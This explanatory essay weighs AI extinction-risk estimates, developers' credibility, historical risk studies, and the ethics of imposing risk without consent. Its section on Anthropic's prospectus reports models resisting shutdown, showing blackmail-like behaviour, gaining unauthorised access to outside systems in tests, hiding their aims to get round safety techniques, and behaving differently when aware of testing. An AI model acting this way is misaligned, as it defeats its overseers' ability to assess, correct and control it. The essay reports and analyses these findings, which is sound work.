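A precise figure may also have no calculation behind it. During the Second World War, physicists at Los Alamos examined whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They argued that it could not and gave no probability. The writer Pearl Buck later reported that the physicist Arthur Compton said the calculated chance was slightly under three in a million. Kent found nothing in the analysis that could produce such a number, and Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, suggested that Compton had made it up.

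The formula applies to large figures too, lowering one near 100% just as it raises one near zero. For example, three arguments might put the risk of extinction by AI at 0.01%, 10% and 99.9%. Suppose that if any one of these arguments is flawed, the risk is 20% instead. The 20% is arbitrary, but the pattern doesn't depend on it much.

| Figure if the argument is sound | With a 10% chance of a flaw | With a 50% chance of a flaw |
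|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 11% | 15% |
| 99.9% | 92% | 60% |

A one-in-ten chance of a flaw multiplies the lowest figure by 200 and hardly changes the middle one. One in ten is a low estimate for arguments about superintelligence, which involve no tested theory and much guesswork about human behaviour. With a 50% chance of a flaw, all three results depend heavily on the 20% figure, which nobody has calculated. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint.

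Speakers may have made this correction already. Hubinger's 10% is presumably what he believes after allowing for his own mistakes, in which case correcting it again would count the same doubt twice. But if extreme figures also include this allowance, they require great confidence in the reasoning behind them. If the chance of extinction is 20% when the reasoning is flawed, as in the table, a person whose final estimate is 0.01% must put the chance of a flaw at no more than 1 in 2,000, and a person whose final estimate is 99.9% must put it at no more than 1 in 800.

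## Whether developers are credible sources for their own risk

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction by waiting for the outcome, so people tend to judge the figure by who gave it. Developers know their systems best, and they also have the most money at stake in what the public thinks of those systems. A developer who says 25% could be lying or honestly mistaken, and most of the argument about motives concerns only whether the developer is lying.

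### Fear as advertising

Critics suspect that a developer's warning of extinction also advertises its product, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Anthropic gave them more reason to suspect this when it sold shares to the public ten weeks after Coxon resigned. Ortutay (2026) wrote in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the enormous risk of AI, combined with its enormous potential, is in some ways the company's main selling point. Anthropic courts business customers by stressing how careful it is, and it presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI.

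Critics on both sides of the debate over how fast AI should develop question Anthropic's sincerity about risk. According to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026), the investor David Sacks, who wants faster development, has long accused the company of using safety fears for political advantage. Max Tegmark, who campaigns for a slowdown, complains that its leaders warn the public about recursive self-improvement while boasting to investors that it is their "competitive advantage". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the share documents closely, partly supports Tegmark's complaint. His *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan.

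If fear sold AI, though, one would expect every company selling AI to use fear, and most don't. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia has probably gained more from the AI boom than any other, told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. A defender of the marketing theory can answer that fear works only for a company that markets itself as cautious. The website The State of AI makes roughly this argument, describing talk of existential risk as a way for Anthropic to set itself apart from competitors.

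Some developers also held these views before they had anything to sell. In February 2015, months before he and others founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By November 2023, when OpenAI was famous and growing fast, he was telling an interviewer that he didn't think we would all go extinct. His public statements had become milder as his stake grew, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings were marketing. His tone was grave again in September 2026, when OpenAI also had lawyers working on a share sale. The reporter Kevin Roose visited Anthropic in 2023 and found that dread was "a dominant theme" there. Willison quotes a passage in which Roose compares himself to a food writer at a trendy restaurant whose kitchen staff only want to talk about food poisoning.

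A developer's early belief in extinction risk is good evidence that the developer is sincere, but rather poor evidence that the belief is accurate. Someone who was already convinced of the risk in 2015 can't have reached that view by studying the models of 2026, and may have interpreted each later model as confirmation.

### What a warning costs

A warning is more believable if it hurts the person who gives it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's leaders believe in the danger, and suppose leaders who believe in it issue warnings 90% of the time. If warnings help to sell shares, leaders who don't believe in the danger might issue them 80% of the time, so hearing one raises the probability that the leaders believe in it to only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%. But if warnings bring lawsuits and hostile officials, leaders who don't believe in the danger might issue them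 only 10% of the time, and hearing one raises the probability to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%.

Developers face no later penalty for stating too high a probability, since a safe decade would barely count as evidence against even Hubinger's figure. Any penalty has to come from how people react now.

Anthropic told investors that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. It thought it might face investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble getting visas for staff. It also warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", which Chakravorti (2026) highlights in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. The fear of litigation was reasonable,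 since nonprofits that sued several developers in November cited the companies' own warnings.

Some of Anthropic's political trouble did not come from its statements about extinction risk. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology because it refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute could have arisen even if Anthropic had never mentioned extinction.

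Regulation can also help the companies that ask for it by burdening smaller competitors more, so a company may profit from a warning even if the warning also costs it money. The warnings didn't keep buyers away from Anthropic's share sale on 19 November, which raised $81.3 billion, and the shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price. This doesn't show that the warnings helped, because nobody knows what the sale would have raised without them.

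The argument that warnings are more credible when the speaker stands to lose by giving them seems stronger for employees than for companies. Coxon gave up his job. Hubinger publicly agreed with him in a post that said the company had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. The post seems unlikely to have been marketing, since the company was preparing to sell shares at the time.

Critics also point to developers' conduct, saying that a company that really feared catastrophe would behave differently. In September 2026 Anthropic said that safety work had taken about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. It released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

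Perhaps it would, but the 6% is hard to interpret. Alignment research may lack ideas and people more than computing power, so doubling the share might achieve little. And someone who thinks competitors will build the technology anyway can believe in a 25% risk and still release a new model. The gap between what a company's leaders say and what the company does is better evidence of how much it will sacrifice for safety than of whether its leaders mean what they say.

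### Who takes the job and who leaves

Even if every employee is honest, a company's staff may be a skewed sample of informed opinion. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to apply to work on AI safety. Suppose that of 100 AI researchers, 80 put the risk of extinction at 1% and 20 put it at 20%, an average of 4.8%. Safety teams hire four of the 80 and ten of the 20. The average on those teams is then (4 × 1% + 10 × 20%) / 14 ≈ 14.6%, about three times the average for all 100 researchers, although nobody has learned anything about AI.

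Resignations have the opposite effect. If five of the ten worried researchers then quit because they feel they can't be part of it, the average among those who remain falls to about 11.6%. Selection could therefore make the staff's figures too high or too low, depending on whether hiring or quitting changes them more.

The same selection occurs in other fields without discrediting them. Volcanologists probably worried about eruptions more than most people before they entered the field, and they are still the right people to ask about a rumbling mountain. But they can check their judgments against actual eruptions, and AI safety researchers have had no comparable check. A listener can partly allow for the selection by asking people who didn't choose their work because of the danger. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers from the whole field gave a median of 5%, which is lower than Hubinger's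 figure but far from zero.

Samuel Marks has remarked that senior people at Anthropic are generally more concerned. If worried employees tended to leave, the long-serving ones should be calmer. Senior people may have seen more alarming evidence, but they may also have joined when the company was small and drew mostly people who already feared AI, which would fit what Roose found in 2023.

Whether someone quits may also depend on how well they tolerate the risk, not just on how large they think it is. Coxon and Hubinger roughly agreed about the danger, but only Coxon left. If that is typical, resignations barely change the average risk estimate inside a company, but they gradually remove the people who find the risk intolerable. The people left to decide how fast to develop AI are those who can live with the risk, and their tolerance for it may be no more typical of the public than a test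 pilot's.

### Skill in building and skill in forecasting

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that a percentage from the head of a science team sounds like an expert estimate, though no relevant expertise exists. Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, contrasts AI with COVID, for which epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks to compare and biological mechanisms that others had tested. Gold adds that the people giving odds of extinction are often young programmers who know alignment well but have little experience of government, infrastructure or how complex systems fail. Hubinger, for example, finished college in 2019. Gold also endorses a post by the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, who thinks it is irresponsible for technologists to spread this kind of fear.

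The point about youth is the weakest part of the case, because Hinton, who has worked on neural networks for decades, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Gold's point about breadth is better, and it applies to Hinton too. A car engine designer can predict how fast next year's model will go, but that skill is little help in predicting how many people will drive it drunk.

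Knowledge of AI systems helps most in predicting the timing of progress, where company leaders have a fairly good record. It helps less in predicting whether present alignment methods will work on future models, and least in predicting how governments, armies and competitors will respond, where a diplomat or historian might do better. Hubinger's single figure combines all three predictions, and a listener can't tell how much of it comes from the part he knows best.

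Gold thinks people at AI companies should warn the public without giving numbers. That would avoid false authority, but the warnings would be as vague as "not zero". Hubinger labelled his number as a personal view, and much of the false authority came from people who repeated it with his job title but without the words "I personally think".

The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that debating the numbers already concedes too much. He complains that the press assumed Coxon and Hubinger must know best because they make the technology. In his view, the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose inventions are beyond the rest of us, and it implies that AI is dangerous precisely because it is the product of their genius. He says the industry also treats technical progress as almost a law of nature, so the option of stopping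 is hardly discussed.

Ball may be right about how the industry gained such influence over the debate, and his last point is important for anyone deciding what to do. But explaining why people believe a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. Ball's title is also a confident forecast about AI and extinction, and he has no better record of such forecasts than the engineers do.

### What insiders can see

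The best reason to listen to developers is that they have evidence outsiders lack. They work with models months before release, read internal incident reports and know which safety methods have failed. If Hubinger's worry about recursive self-improvement rests on what he has watched Claude do inside the company, an outsider may find it far-fetched only because they haven't seen the same evidence.

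Outsiders can't weigh evidence that developers don't publish. An employee with alarming private data and an employee with a strong hunch would both write "more than 10%". Anthropic has promised to publish more about how it uses AI to build new models, which would help outsiders tell the two cases apart.

Anthropic itself also describes limits to insiders' evidence. It told investors that models' awareness of being tested creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", and that some abilities may be discovered only after release. Its models have become better at getting round certain safety techniques, for example by hiding their aims, and it said this may reduce its ability to measure alignment. These admissions should mainly lower confidence in reassuring reports. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, the developer's findings will look too good,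 and it is much harder to see how the same problem could make them look too bad.

### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that sells shares to the American public must first file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors can sue the company, its directors and the officers who sign if the document contains a materially false statement or a misleading omission. The State of AI pointed out in September 2026 that Anthropic had until then been able to talk about existential risk with unusually few consequences. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how the lawyers would word that risk.

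Anthropic published the document on 26 October. Its central sentence begins, "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", then mentions regulators, policymakers and others in the industry. The concerns are that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people build or run it without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk "briefly only in the passive voice" and plays down the danger quite a lot.

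Anthropic has asserted very little in this sentence. It reports what some people think without adopting their view as its own. The sentence is true as long as somebody at the company has raised such concerns, and Hubinger's posts alone would be enough. An investor could hardly show it to be false, whether the real risk is one in a million or one in two.

The prospectus does not appear to give any probability of extinction, and none of the reporters who searched its risk section for the most startling lines quotes one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, gives a range of 10% to 25%, but she takes it from the public statements of Amodei, the chief executive. The company apparently left the odds he had stated publicly out of a document in which a false statement carries liability. This doesn't show that Amodei was insincere, since no law required a number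 and any number would have given opposing lawyers something to compare with internal emails.

Liability is also a one-sided test, because companies can be punished for hiding a risk but almost never for listing too many. Lawyers therefore list every risk they can think of, so the length of the risk section, 93 of 335 pages, means less than many people think. A chart in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's and 50,400 for the second-longest, from the quantum computer maker Quantinuum. Still, few if any companies have ever told investors that their technology might threaten humanity, and Anthropic could have said much less. Its decision to keep the warning is modest evidence that its talk of danger was not only for show.

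The concrete disclosures are more useful as evidence because they could be shown to be false. Anthropic reported that its models had tried to resist being shut down and had shown behaviour resembling blackmail. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests, though it found no sign that they were pursuing goals of their own.

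Insurance might have supplied an outside estimate of the risk, because an insurer that covered AI disasters would have to price them and would lose money if the price was too low. However, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic incident might cause more harm than any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that the company thinks insurers may also lack the expertise. Even if insurers had unlimited money, their prices would not be a guide to the risk of extinction, because they would never have to pay that claim.

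The share price is no better as evidence, because the $81.3 billion can't show that buyers disbelieved the warning. If an investor fully accepts a 10% chance that everyone dies within the decade, that possibility takes the same tenth off the value of shares in Anthropic and in a soap manufacturer, so selling one to buy the other offers no protection. The investor might sensibly save less and spend sooner, but has no reason to avoid Anthropic in particular.

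Chakravorti observes that the document presents harms as risks to Anthropic. A catastrophe matters there because it could damage the company's reputation, revenue or legal position. He suggests that Anthropic should file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the risks to everybody else, because it is a public benefit corporation with a duty to consider people affected by its conduct. Such a statement would be a better test of what the company believes about extinction if the public had some remedy when it was misleading.

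### The space shuttle and the reactor study

In two older cases, outsiders examined an organisation's own risk estimate. One was the space shuttle, where NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch and engineers put it at about 1 in 100. In an appendix to the official report on the loss of Challenger, Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure would allow a launch every day for nearly 300 years with only one expected loss.

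Feynman could also compare the figure with the record of earlier rockets. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 24. Allowing for improvements, a mature rocket might fail once in 50 flights, or once in 100 with special care. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew. The shuttle did, and they inferred from its need to be safe that its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

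He suggested that the managers may have exaggerated their figure to keep government money coming, or may have believed it because they were so out of touch with their engineers. An organisation can therefore be badly wrong in its own favour without anyone lying.

The other case began with much more careful work. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. A team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen had started it for the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The team traced possible accidents back to combinations of pump failures, valve failures and human errors, estimated how often each would occur, and combined the results. They estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The study's summary compared the danger to the public with that from meteorites.

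In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method and wanted regulators to use it more, but found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its numbers. The group could not say whether the estimates were too high or too low. One difficulty was that a single cause can disable several safety systems at once, as in 1975 when a worker's candle set fire to cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The group also thought the study's summary was misleading.

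In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its support for the summary and the overall risk figure. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American commercial reactors had by then run for fewer than 1,000 reactor-years, so the study's figure implied a chance below 5% of a meltdown in that time. The accident suggests that this estimate, like NASA's, was too low, although one accident can't establish a rate. The team's reasoning was better than its total, since it had singled out small leaks and operators' mistakes, both of which contributed to the accident.

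Lewis's group could find specific faults because Rasmussen's team had shown how it reached its result. Hubinger and Amodei have given overall probabilities without showing how they reached them, so a similar review of their figures would have no reasoning to check.

NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission both understated their own risks, and both needed the public to feel safe. Their cases fit the rule that organisations err in the direction of their interests as well as they fit the rule that organisations always understate their risks. If organisations always understate their risks, the danger from AI is even greater than developers say. If they err in the direction of their interests, the credibility of the developers' figures depends on what those interests are. If AI developers also need the public to feel safe, their high figures are statements against their own interest and deserve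 more weight. If they gain from seeming to hold a dangerous power, the rule suggests that the figures are too high. The older cases don't establish which interest AI developers have.

A company that markets itself as cautious benefits most if people believe that AI in general is very dangerous but that its own models are in good hands. Anthropic's statements roughly fit this pattern. The company says that its present models pose a low risk, that future superintelligence poses a grave one, and that its share sale will help reduce the danger. Each of these claims may be true. But NASA's example is a reason to be most suspicious of the reassuring ones, especially the claim that Anthropic's participation makes everyone safer, because its business depends on that claim far more than on Amodei's 25%.

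## Whether anyone may accept a risk of extinction for others

Even if Hubinger's and Amodei's figures are honest and roughly right, the people in danger can object that nobody asked them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, has made this objection repeatedly. TeamDay's *Stuart Russell* quotes him as saying that the heads of AI companies are playing Russian roulette with every human being on Earth, "without our permission". (One bullet in a six-chamber revolver gives about a 17% chance of death.) Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports that Russell later also blamed governments, telling the news agency AFP that letting private companies do this was "a total dereliction of duty". Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t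 Exist* makes a similar complaint in its title.

The objection can take the form of an argument with three premises.

1. Exposing people to a serious risk of death requires their consent, or a decision by an authority entitled to decide for them.
2. The people whom superintelligence would endanger have not consented.
3. Developers are not an authority entitled to decide for them.

Therefore, developers may not accept the risk on other people's behalf. The argument doesn't depend on Hubinger's 10%, since a much smaller risk of death would still be serious. But there are objections to every premise.

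### Driving and the right not to be put at risk

The first premise seems to forbid much of ordinary life. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it, and airlines endanger people who live under flight paths and never fly. Smith notes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (2024) that many philosophers believe in a right not to be put at risk, but that attempts to state it precisely run into "notorious puzzles".

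Hansson (2004) argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that other considerations can override it. If the right were absolute, any resident could stop the others from driving through town or heating a house with coal. Hansson cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's objection to ignoring risks below some probability, which is that a theory on which stealing a pin violates someone's rights has no principled way to choose the cut-off.

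Hansson asks instead when someone may override the right, and works through five possible rules.

| Exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| the total benefits outweigh it | One person may suffer for another's gain |
| the benefits to that person outweigh it | This would stop all traffic, because a stranger's driving does the pedestrian no good |
| several people run the same risk under an arrangement that benefits that person | This allows driving, but not two factories whose neighbours each use the other factory's product |
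| it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage | A lower class could do all the dangerous work and gain almost nothing |
| it belongs to a fair system of that kind | This is Hansson's own proposal, which he calls preliminary |

Driving can pass the last test, because pedestrians rely on ambulances and delivery vans and are allowed to drive on the same terms as everyone else. The first premise is therefore too strict, and should also allow risks that belong to a fair system of exchange.

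Superintelligence doesn't seem to be part of such a system today. A farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot bears the same risk of extinction as an Anthropic shareholder. The farmer doesn't expose the shareholder to any comparable risk, and no arrangement guarantees the farmer a share of the gains. Developers may reply that better medicine could eventually reach Malawi, but Hansson's rule requires a fair share, and so far the farmer can only hope for one. Ordinary risks also even out over time, because a pedestrian who has a near miss today benefits from the roads tomorrow, whereas extinction would leave nobody to benefit later.

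Hansson has also helped develop a way of analysing risks that separates the people who decide, the people who gain and the people who are exposed to the risk. A patient who chooses an operation belongs to all three groups, and on the roads the groups largely overlap. With superintelligence, a few company leaders decide, investors and staff gain first, and everyone is exposed.

The leaders would die too, but that may not make them careful enough. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity. One reason is that someone who hopes AI will help them live much longer, and doesn't care about later generations, has more to gain from haste and less to lose.

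### Consent through use and consent through benefit

Someone might object to the second premise that people who have heard the warnings and still use chatbots have tacitly consented to the risk. A diner who orders a meal does tacitly agree to pay for it. But the diner, unlike the chatbot user, knows what the agreement is and could have avoided the bill by leaving.

Someone who asks Claude to fix a spreadsheet accepts at most the risks of Claude itself, and cancelling the subscription does not protect them from a future superintelligence. The philosopher David Hume made a similar point about governments in 1748. He argued that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep does not consent to the captain's rule by staying, if he can leave only by jumping into the sea. Investors who bought Anthropic's shares after reading about "existential risks to humanity" came closer to consenting, but they could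 consent only for themselves.

A second reply appeals to hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if they thought it through. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) can be used to support this reply. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases of old age that a superintelligence might cure. He thinks building it is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. In his simplest model, which counts only the remaining years of people now alive, launching superintelligence raises average life expectancy unless the chance of annihilation exceeds about 97%. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

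An average gain in life expectancy wouldn't show that everyone would agree. Bostrom himself says old, sick or poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than comfortable, secure people. Suppose success would add 20 years to everyone's life and the risk of extinction is 40%. A grandmother with five years left could expect 0.6 × 25 = 15 years if the launch goes ahead, so she gains. Her granddaughter, with 70 years left, could expect 0.6 × 90 = 54, so she loses. If success gave both of them more than a thousand years, both would gain, but their agreement would depend on a promise that nobody can check.

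People may also reasonably refuse a gamble that has a good average result. Hansson notes that averages are a reliable guide for a policy such as compulsory seat belts, because chance evens out over many accidents. It can't even out over a single event that might kill everyone. Bostrom accepts that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die at once. When he allows for this caution in later models, fairly short delays are still best in many cases.

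Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom's paper contains "not a word about consent". He doubts that ordinary people share Bostrom's priorities. He expects that most would think it a mad question if someone asked what risk of dying in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000.

Bostrom's comparison with surgery also makes the lack of consent easier to see. Ana, the patient who refused a spinal operation with a 5% risk of death, was entitled to refuse even if the operation would have been good for her. Doctors rely on hypothetical consent when they can't ask the patient, such as when the patient is unconscious, but most of the people superintelligence would endanger can answer. Developing superintelligence would also be like a single operation on the whole world, so Ana couldn't refuse it while Ben accepted it.

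Haggstrom concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which even he finds "a bit much". He asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. That would be far better than asking nobody, but it is a collective decision rather than consent by each person. People who voted no would still face the risk against their will, so the majority would need the right to decide for them.

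### What each person could object to

Contractualism is a moral theory meant to respect individuals without giving each of them a veto. According to its best-known defender, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an action is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on their own behalf, so different people's small complaints don't add up. On this view, it is better to save one person from a fatal illness than to spare any number of people a mild headache.

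Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risk. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains the disagreement with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each child separately has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death |
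| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy, and 1,000 children whose identities are known die |

Frick judges a choice by each person's prospects before the outcome is known, which philosophers call the ex ante test. This test favours Vaccine 2, because a parent who cared only about one child would choose it. The ex post test is based on the complaints of those who end up harmed. It favours Vaccine 1, because about 1,000 children will die under Vaccine 2, and each of them has a much stronger complaint than a child whose leg is paralysed by Vaccine 1. Scanlon originally used the ex post test but later changed his position, crediting Frick.

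Both tests have awkward results. According to *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), the ex post test makes the risks of most public policy hard to justify, while the ex ante test may turn into ordinary cost-benefit reasoning.

Rüger argues against the ex ante test with a story about a villain who puts 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. The villain will either shoot at the weak box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, disfiguring those hostages but leaving them alive. If everyone can see who is in the weak box, both tests require saving that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one, and the ex ante test permits the villain to kill whoever is inside. Rüger sees no reason why hiding the victim's identity should make the killing acceptable. Suikkanen proposes a compromise that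 counts both the harms that happen and the risks people have to live under.

These examples involve risks that harm some people and spare others, whereas extinction would kill everyone together. A comparable case would be a fourth vaccine with a 99.9% chance of leaving all the children healthy and a 0.1% chance of killing them all. Each child's prospects are the same as with Vaccine 2, so the two vaccines are equally good under the ex ante test.

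The result of the ex post test depends on whether a complaint counts less when it is unlikely that anyone will have it. With Vaccine 2, some child will almost certainly die and so have a complaint. With Vaccine 4, there is a 99.9% chance that no child will die. If unlikely complaints count less, Vaccine 4 does far better than Vaccine 2. If every possible complaint counts in full, the test rejects both vaccines and would also forbid driving. Many people would find it worst that Vaccine 4 might leave no children at all, and neither test captures this.

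For superintelligence, the ex ante test compares the strongest complaint on each side. In the earlier example, the granddaughter would lose 16 expected years of life if the launch went ahead, and her grandmother would lose ten if it were cancelled. The granddaughter has the stronger complaint, so the launch should not go ahead. If success would let people live for a thousand years, the launch would easily pass. The test can therefore permit a large risk of extinction if the forecast benefits are large enough. It should also compare launching now with waiting, because a person who would gain from an immediate launch could still object that a delay would have offered better odds.

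Under the stricter version of the ex post test, the complaints of people who would die are enough to rule out the launch at any realistic probability of extinction. The more lenient version discounts those complaints by that probability, so applying it also requires a believable estimate.

People harmed by ordinary risks can sometimes be compensated. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, asks what we owe to people who suffer severe harm from useful but risky activities. After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so a developer can't justify the risk by promising to compensate people later.

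### Power to impose risk

In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," his mother said. Maheshwari and Nyholm argue in *Dominating Risk Impositions* (2022) that the company wronged the family even though the car missed the boy.

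They call this wrong "domination", a term they take from the philosopher Philip Pettit. One party dominates another if it can interfere with the other's choices whenever it likes and with impunity. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. In the same way, the safety of people in Chandler depended on decisions they could not control or contest.

This objection could apply to AI developers even if the risk of extinction were much smaller than they say. One reply is that developers aren't free to act as they like. According to Bove, Russell thinks every leading AI chief executive wants to "disarm" but none can do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. But on Pettit's account, what matters is whether the people at risk have control, and this pressure gives them none. Any effective check has to work before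 extinction happens, because nobody could punish a company afterwards, as courts can after a car crash.

Maheshwari and Nyholm consider the objection that their account also condemns driving, or playing frisbee in a crowded park. They answer that domination counts against an activity but that other considerations can outweigh it. A developer could likewise argue that curing ageing outweighs the domination. But the developer could reduce the domination without giving up the cure, by letting the people at risk take part in the decision and challenge it. Maheshwari and Nyholm would add to Hansson's rule the condition that the system of risk-taking must not involve domination. A government that decided in secret and answered to nobody would fail this condition, just as a company would.

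### Children and future people

Pettit's account concerns relations between adults, and Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that wronging a child may mean something else, such as failing in a duty of care. They discuss He Jiankui, the Chinese researcher who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of two healthy embryos to make them resistant to HIV. The ethicist Julian Savulescu called this "genetic Russian Roulette". He thought such an experiment might one day be reasonable for embryos that would otherwise certainly die, because it could save their lives, but that for healthy babies it was only "life-risking".

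The same distinction weakens Bostrom's comparison with surgery. An 85-year-old with heart disease may have little to lose from a dangerous operation. A healthy six-year-old will also die one day, but no responsible surgeon would offer her an operation now with a 10% death rate to prevent death from old age, because there are decades in which to develop a safer one. Her parents can consent to treatment in her interest, but they can't consent for the children next door, and developers aren't guardians of any of these children.

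People who don't exist yet can't consent either. Some of them would have strong complaints about an existential catastrophe that left humanity alive. If AI took lasting control of the world, people born a century later would live under it, having had no chance to prevent it.

Extinction is harder to assess, because people who are never born cannot have a complaint. A contractualist may conclude that their absence wrongs nobody, while someone who judges outcomes by their overall value may consider it the greatest loss of all. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of his paper, although he notes that his earlier work found very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Haggstrom strongly objects to the omission. He points out that many living people care about what happens after they die, so counting only their remaining years leaves out something that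 matters to them now.

Children and future people can't consent, so someone has to decide for them. The first premise allows this if the decision comes from an authority entitled to make it.

### What government permission amounts to

Nobody has given developers the authority to decide for humanity, so the third premise looks secure. But the argument has a gap, because a body with legitimate authority might have approved the risk. Developers can point out that elected governments have heard the warnings and left AI development legal.

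An activity can be legal because a parliament examined its dangers and allowed it, as with a licensed nuclear reactor, or because parliament hasn't yet considered it, as with a new chemical. Parliament has made a decision about the dangers only in the first case. When Russell accuses governments of neglecting their duty, he implies that they haven't properly decided about AI.

Bove reports that the Trump administration has favoured a pro-market approach in the United States and sought to scrap most state-level AI rules. Because an elected government made that choice, developers have a better case for imposing the risk than they would if the government had been silent. But choosing to have few rules doesn't show that the government weighed the risk of extinction and accepted it.

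Even if the United States government explicitly decided to accept the risk, it could claim a right to do so only for the people who live there, about 4% of the world's population. It can claim some right to expose them to danger, as it does in war, because they can vote it out, but it has no such claim over people in Indonesia or Nigeria.

In an interview for Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell set a stricter condition. He said human-level AI should come only when it is clear how to make it safe, in a way that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts. Peng Zhang of Z.ai signed a call with a very similar condition in 2025. Russell also said companies should have to prove that their systems are safe and benefit people.

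### If others would build it anyway

Developers also argue that someone else will build superintelligence if they don't, a defence that doesn't require them to have standing. Coxon reported that people inside Anthropic reason this way. Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, reports that Russell had heard the same argument from the head of a leading AI company, who was frightened of the consequences but felt unable to slow down because rivals would overtake the company.

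If the defence is that the company lowers the risk by taking part, it assumes that others would build superintelligence about as soon without the company, that the company is more careful than they are, and that its participation doesn't make the race much more dangerous. The invented figures below show how much the risk depends on these assumptions. In the second and third rows, the careful company has a 50% chance of finishing first.

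| What the careful company does | Chance that anyone builds superintelligence | Extinction risk if the careful company is first | Extinction risk if a rival is first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 80% | – | 30% | 24% |
| Joins, without affecting the others | 80% | 10% | 30% | 16% |
| Joins and speeds up the race | 95% | 20% | 40% | 28.5% |

In the second row, the total is 0.80 × (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30%) = 16%, so joining makes everyone safer. In the third row, the company is still twice as careful as its rivals, but joining makes everyone less safe. Its progress has made it more likely that someone builds superintelligence, and competition has led everyone to take less care.

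A careful company that joins the field could lower or raise the total risk. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could move AI development to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries, and the same could happen if only the careful companies stopped. He also notes that a company in the lead could use its lead to take extra precautions, although he thinks any current lead amounts to a few months. But a successful new company also attracts investment to the field and gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Being more careful than competitors is therefore not enough to show that joining lowers the total risk.

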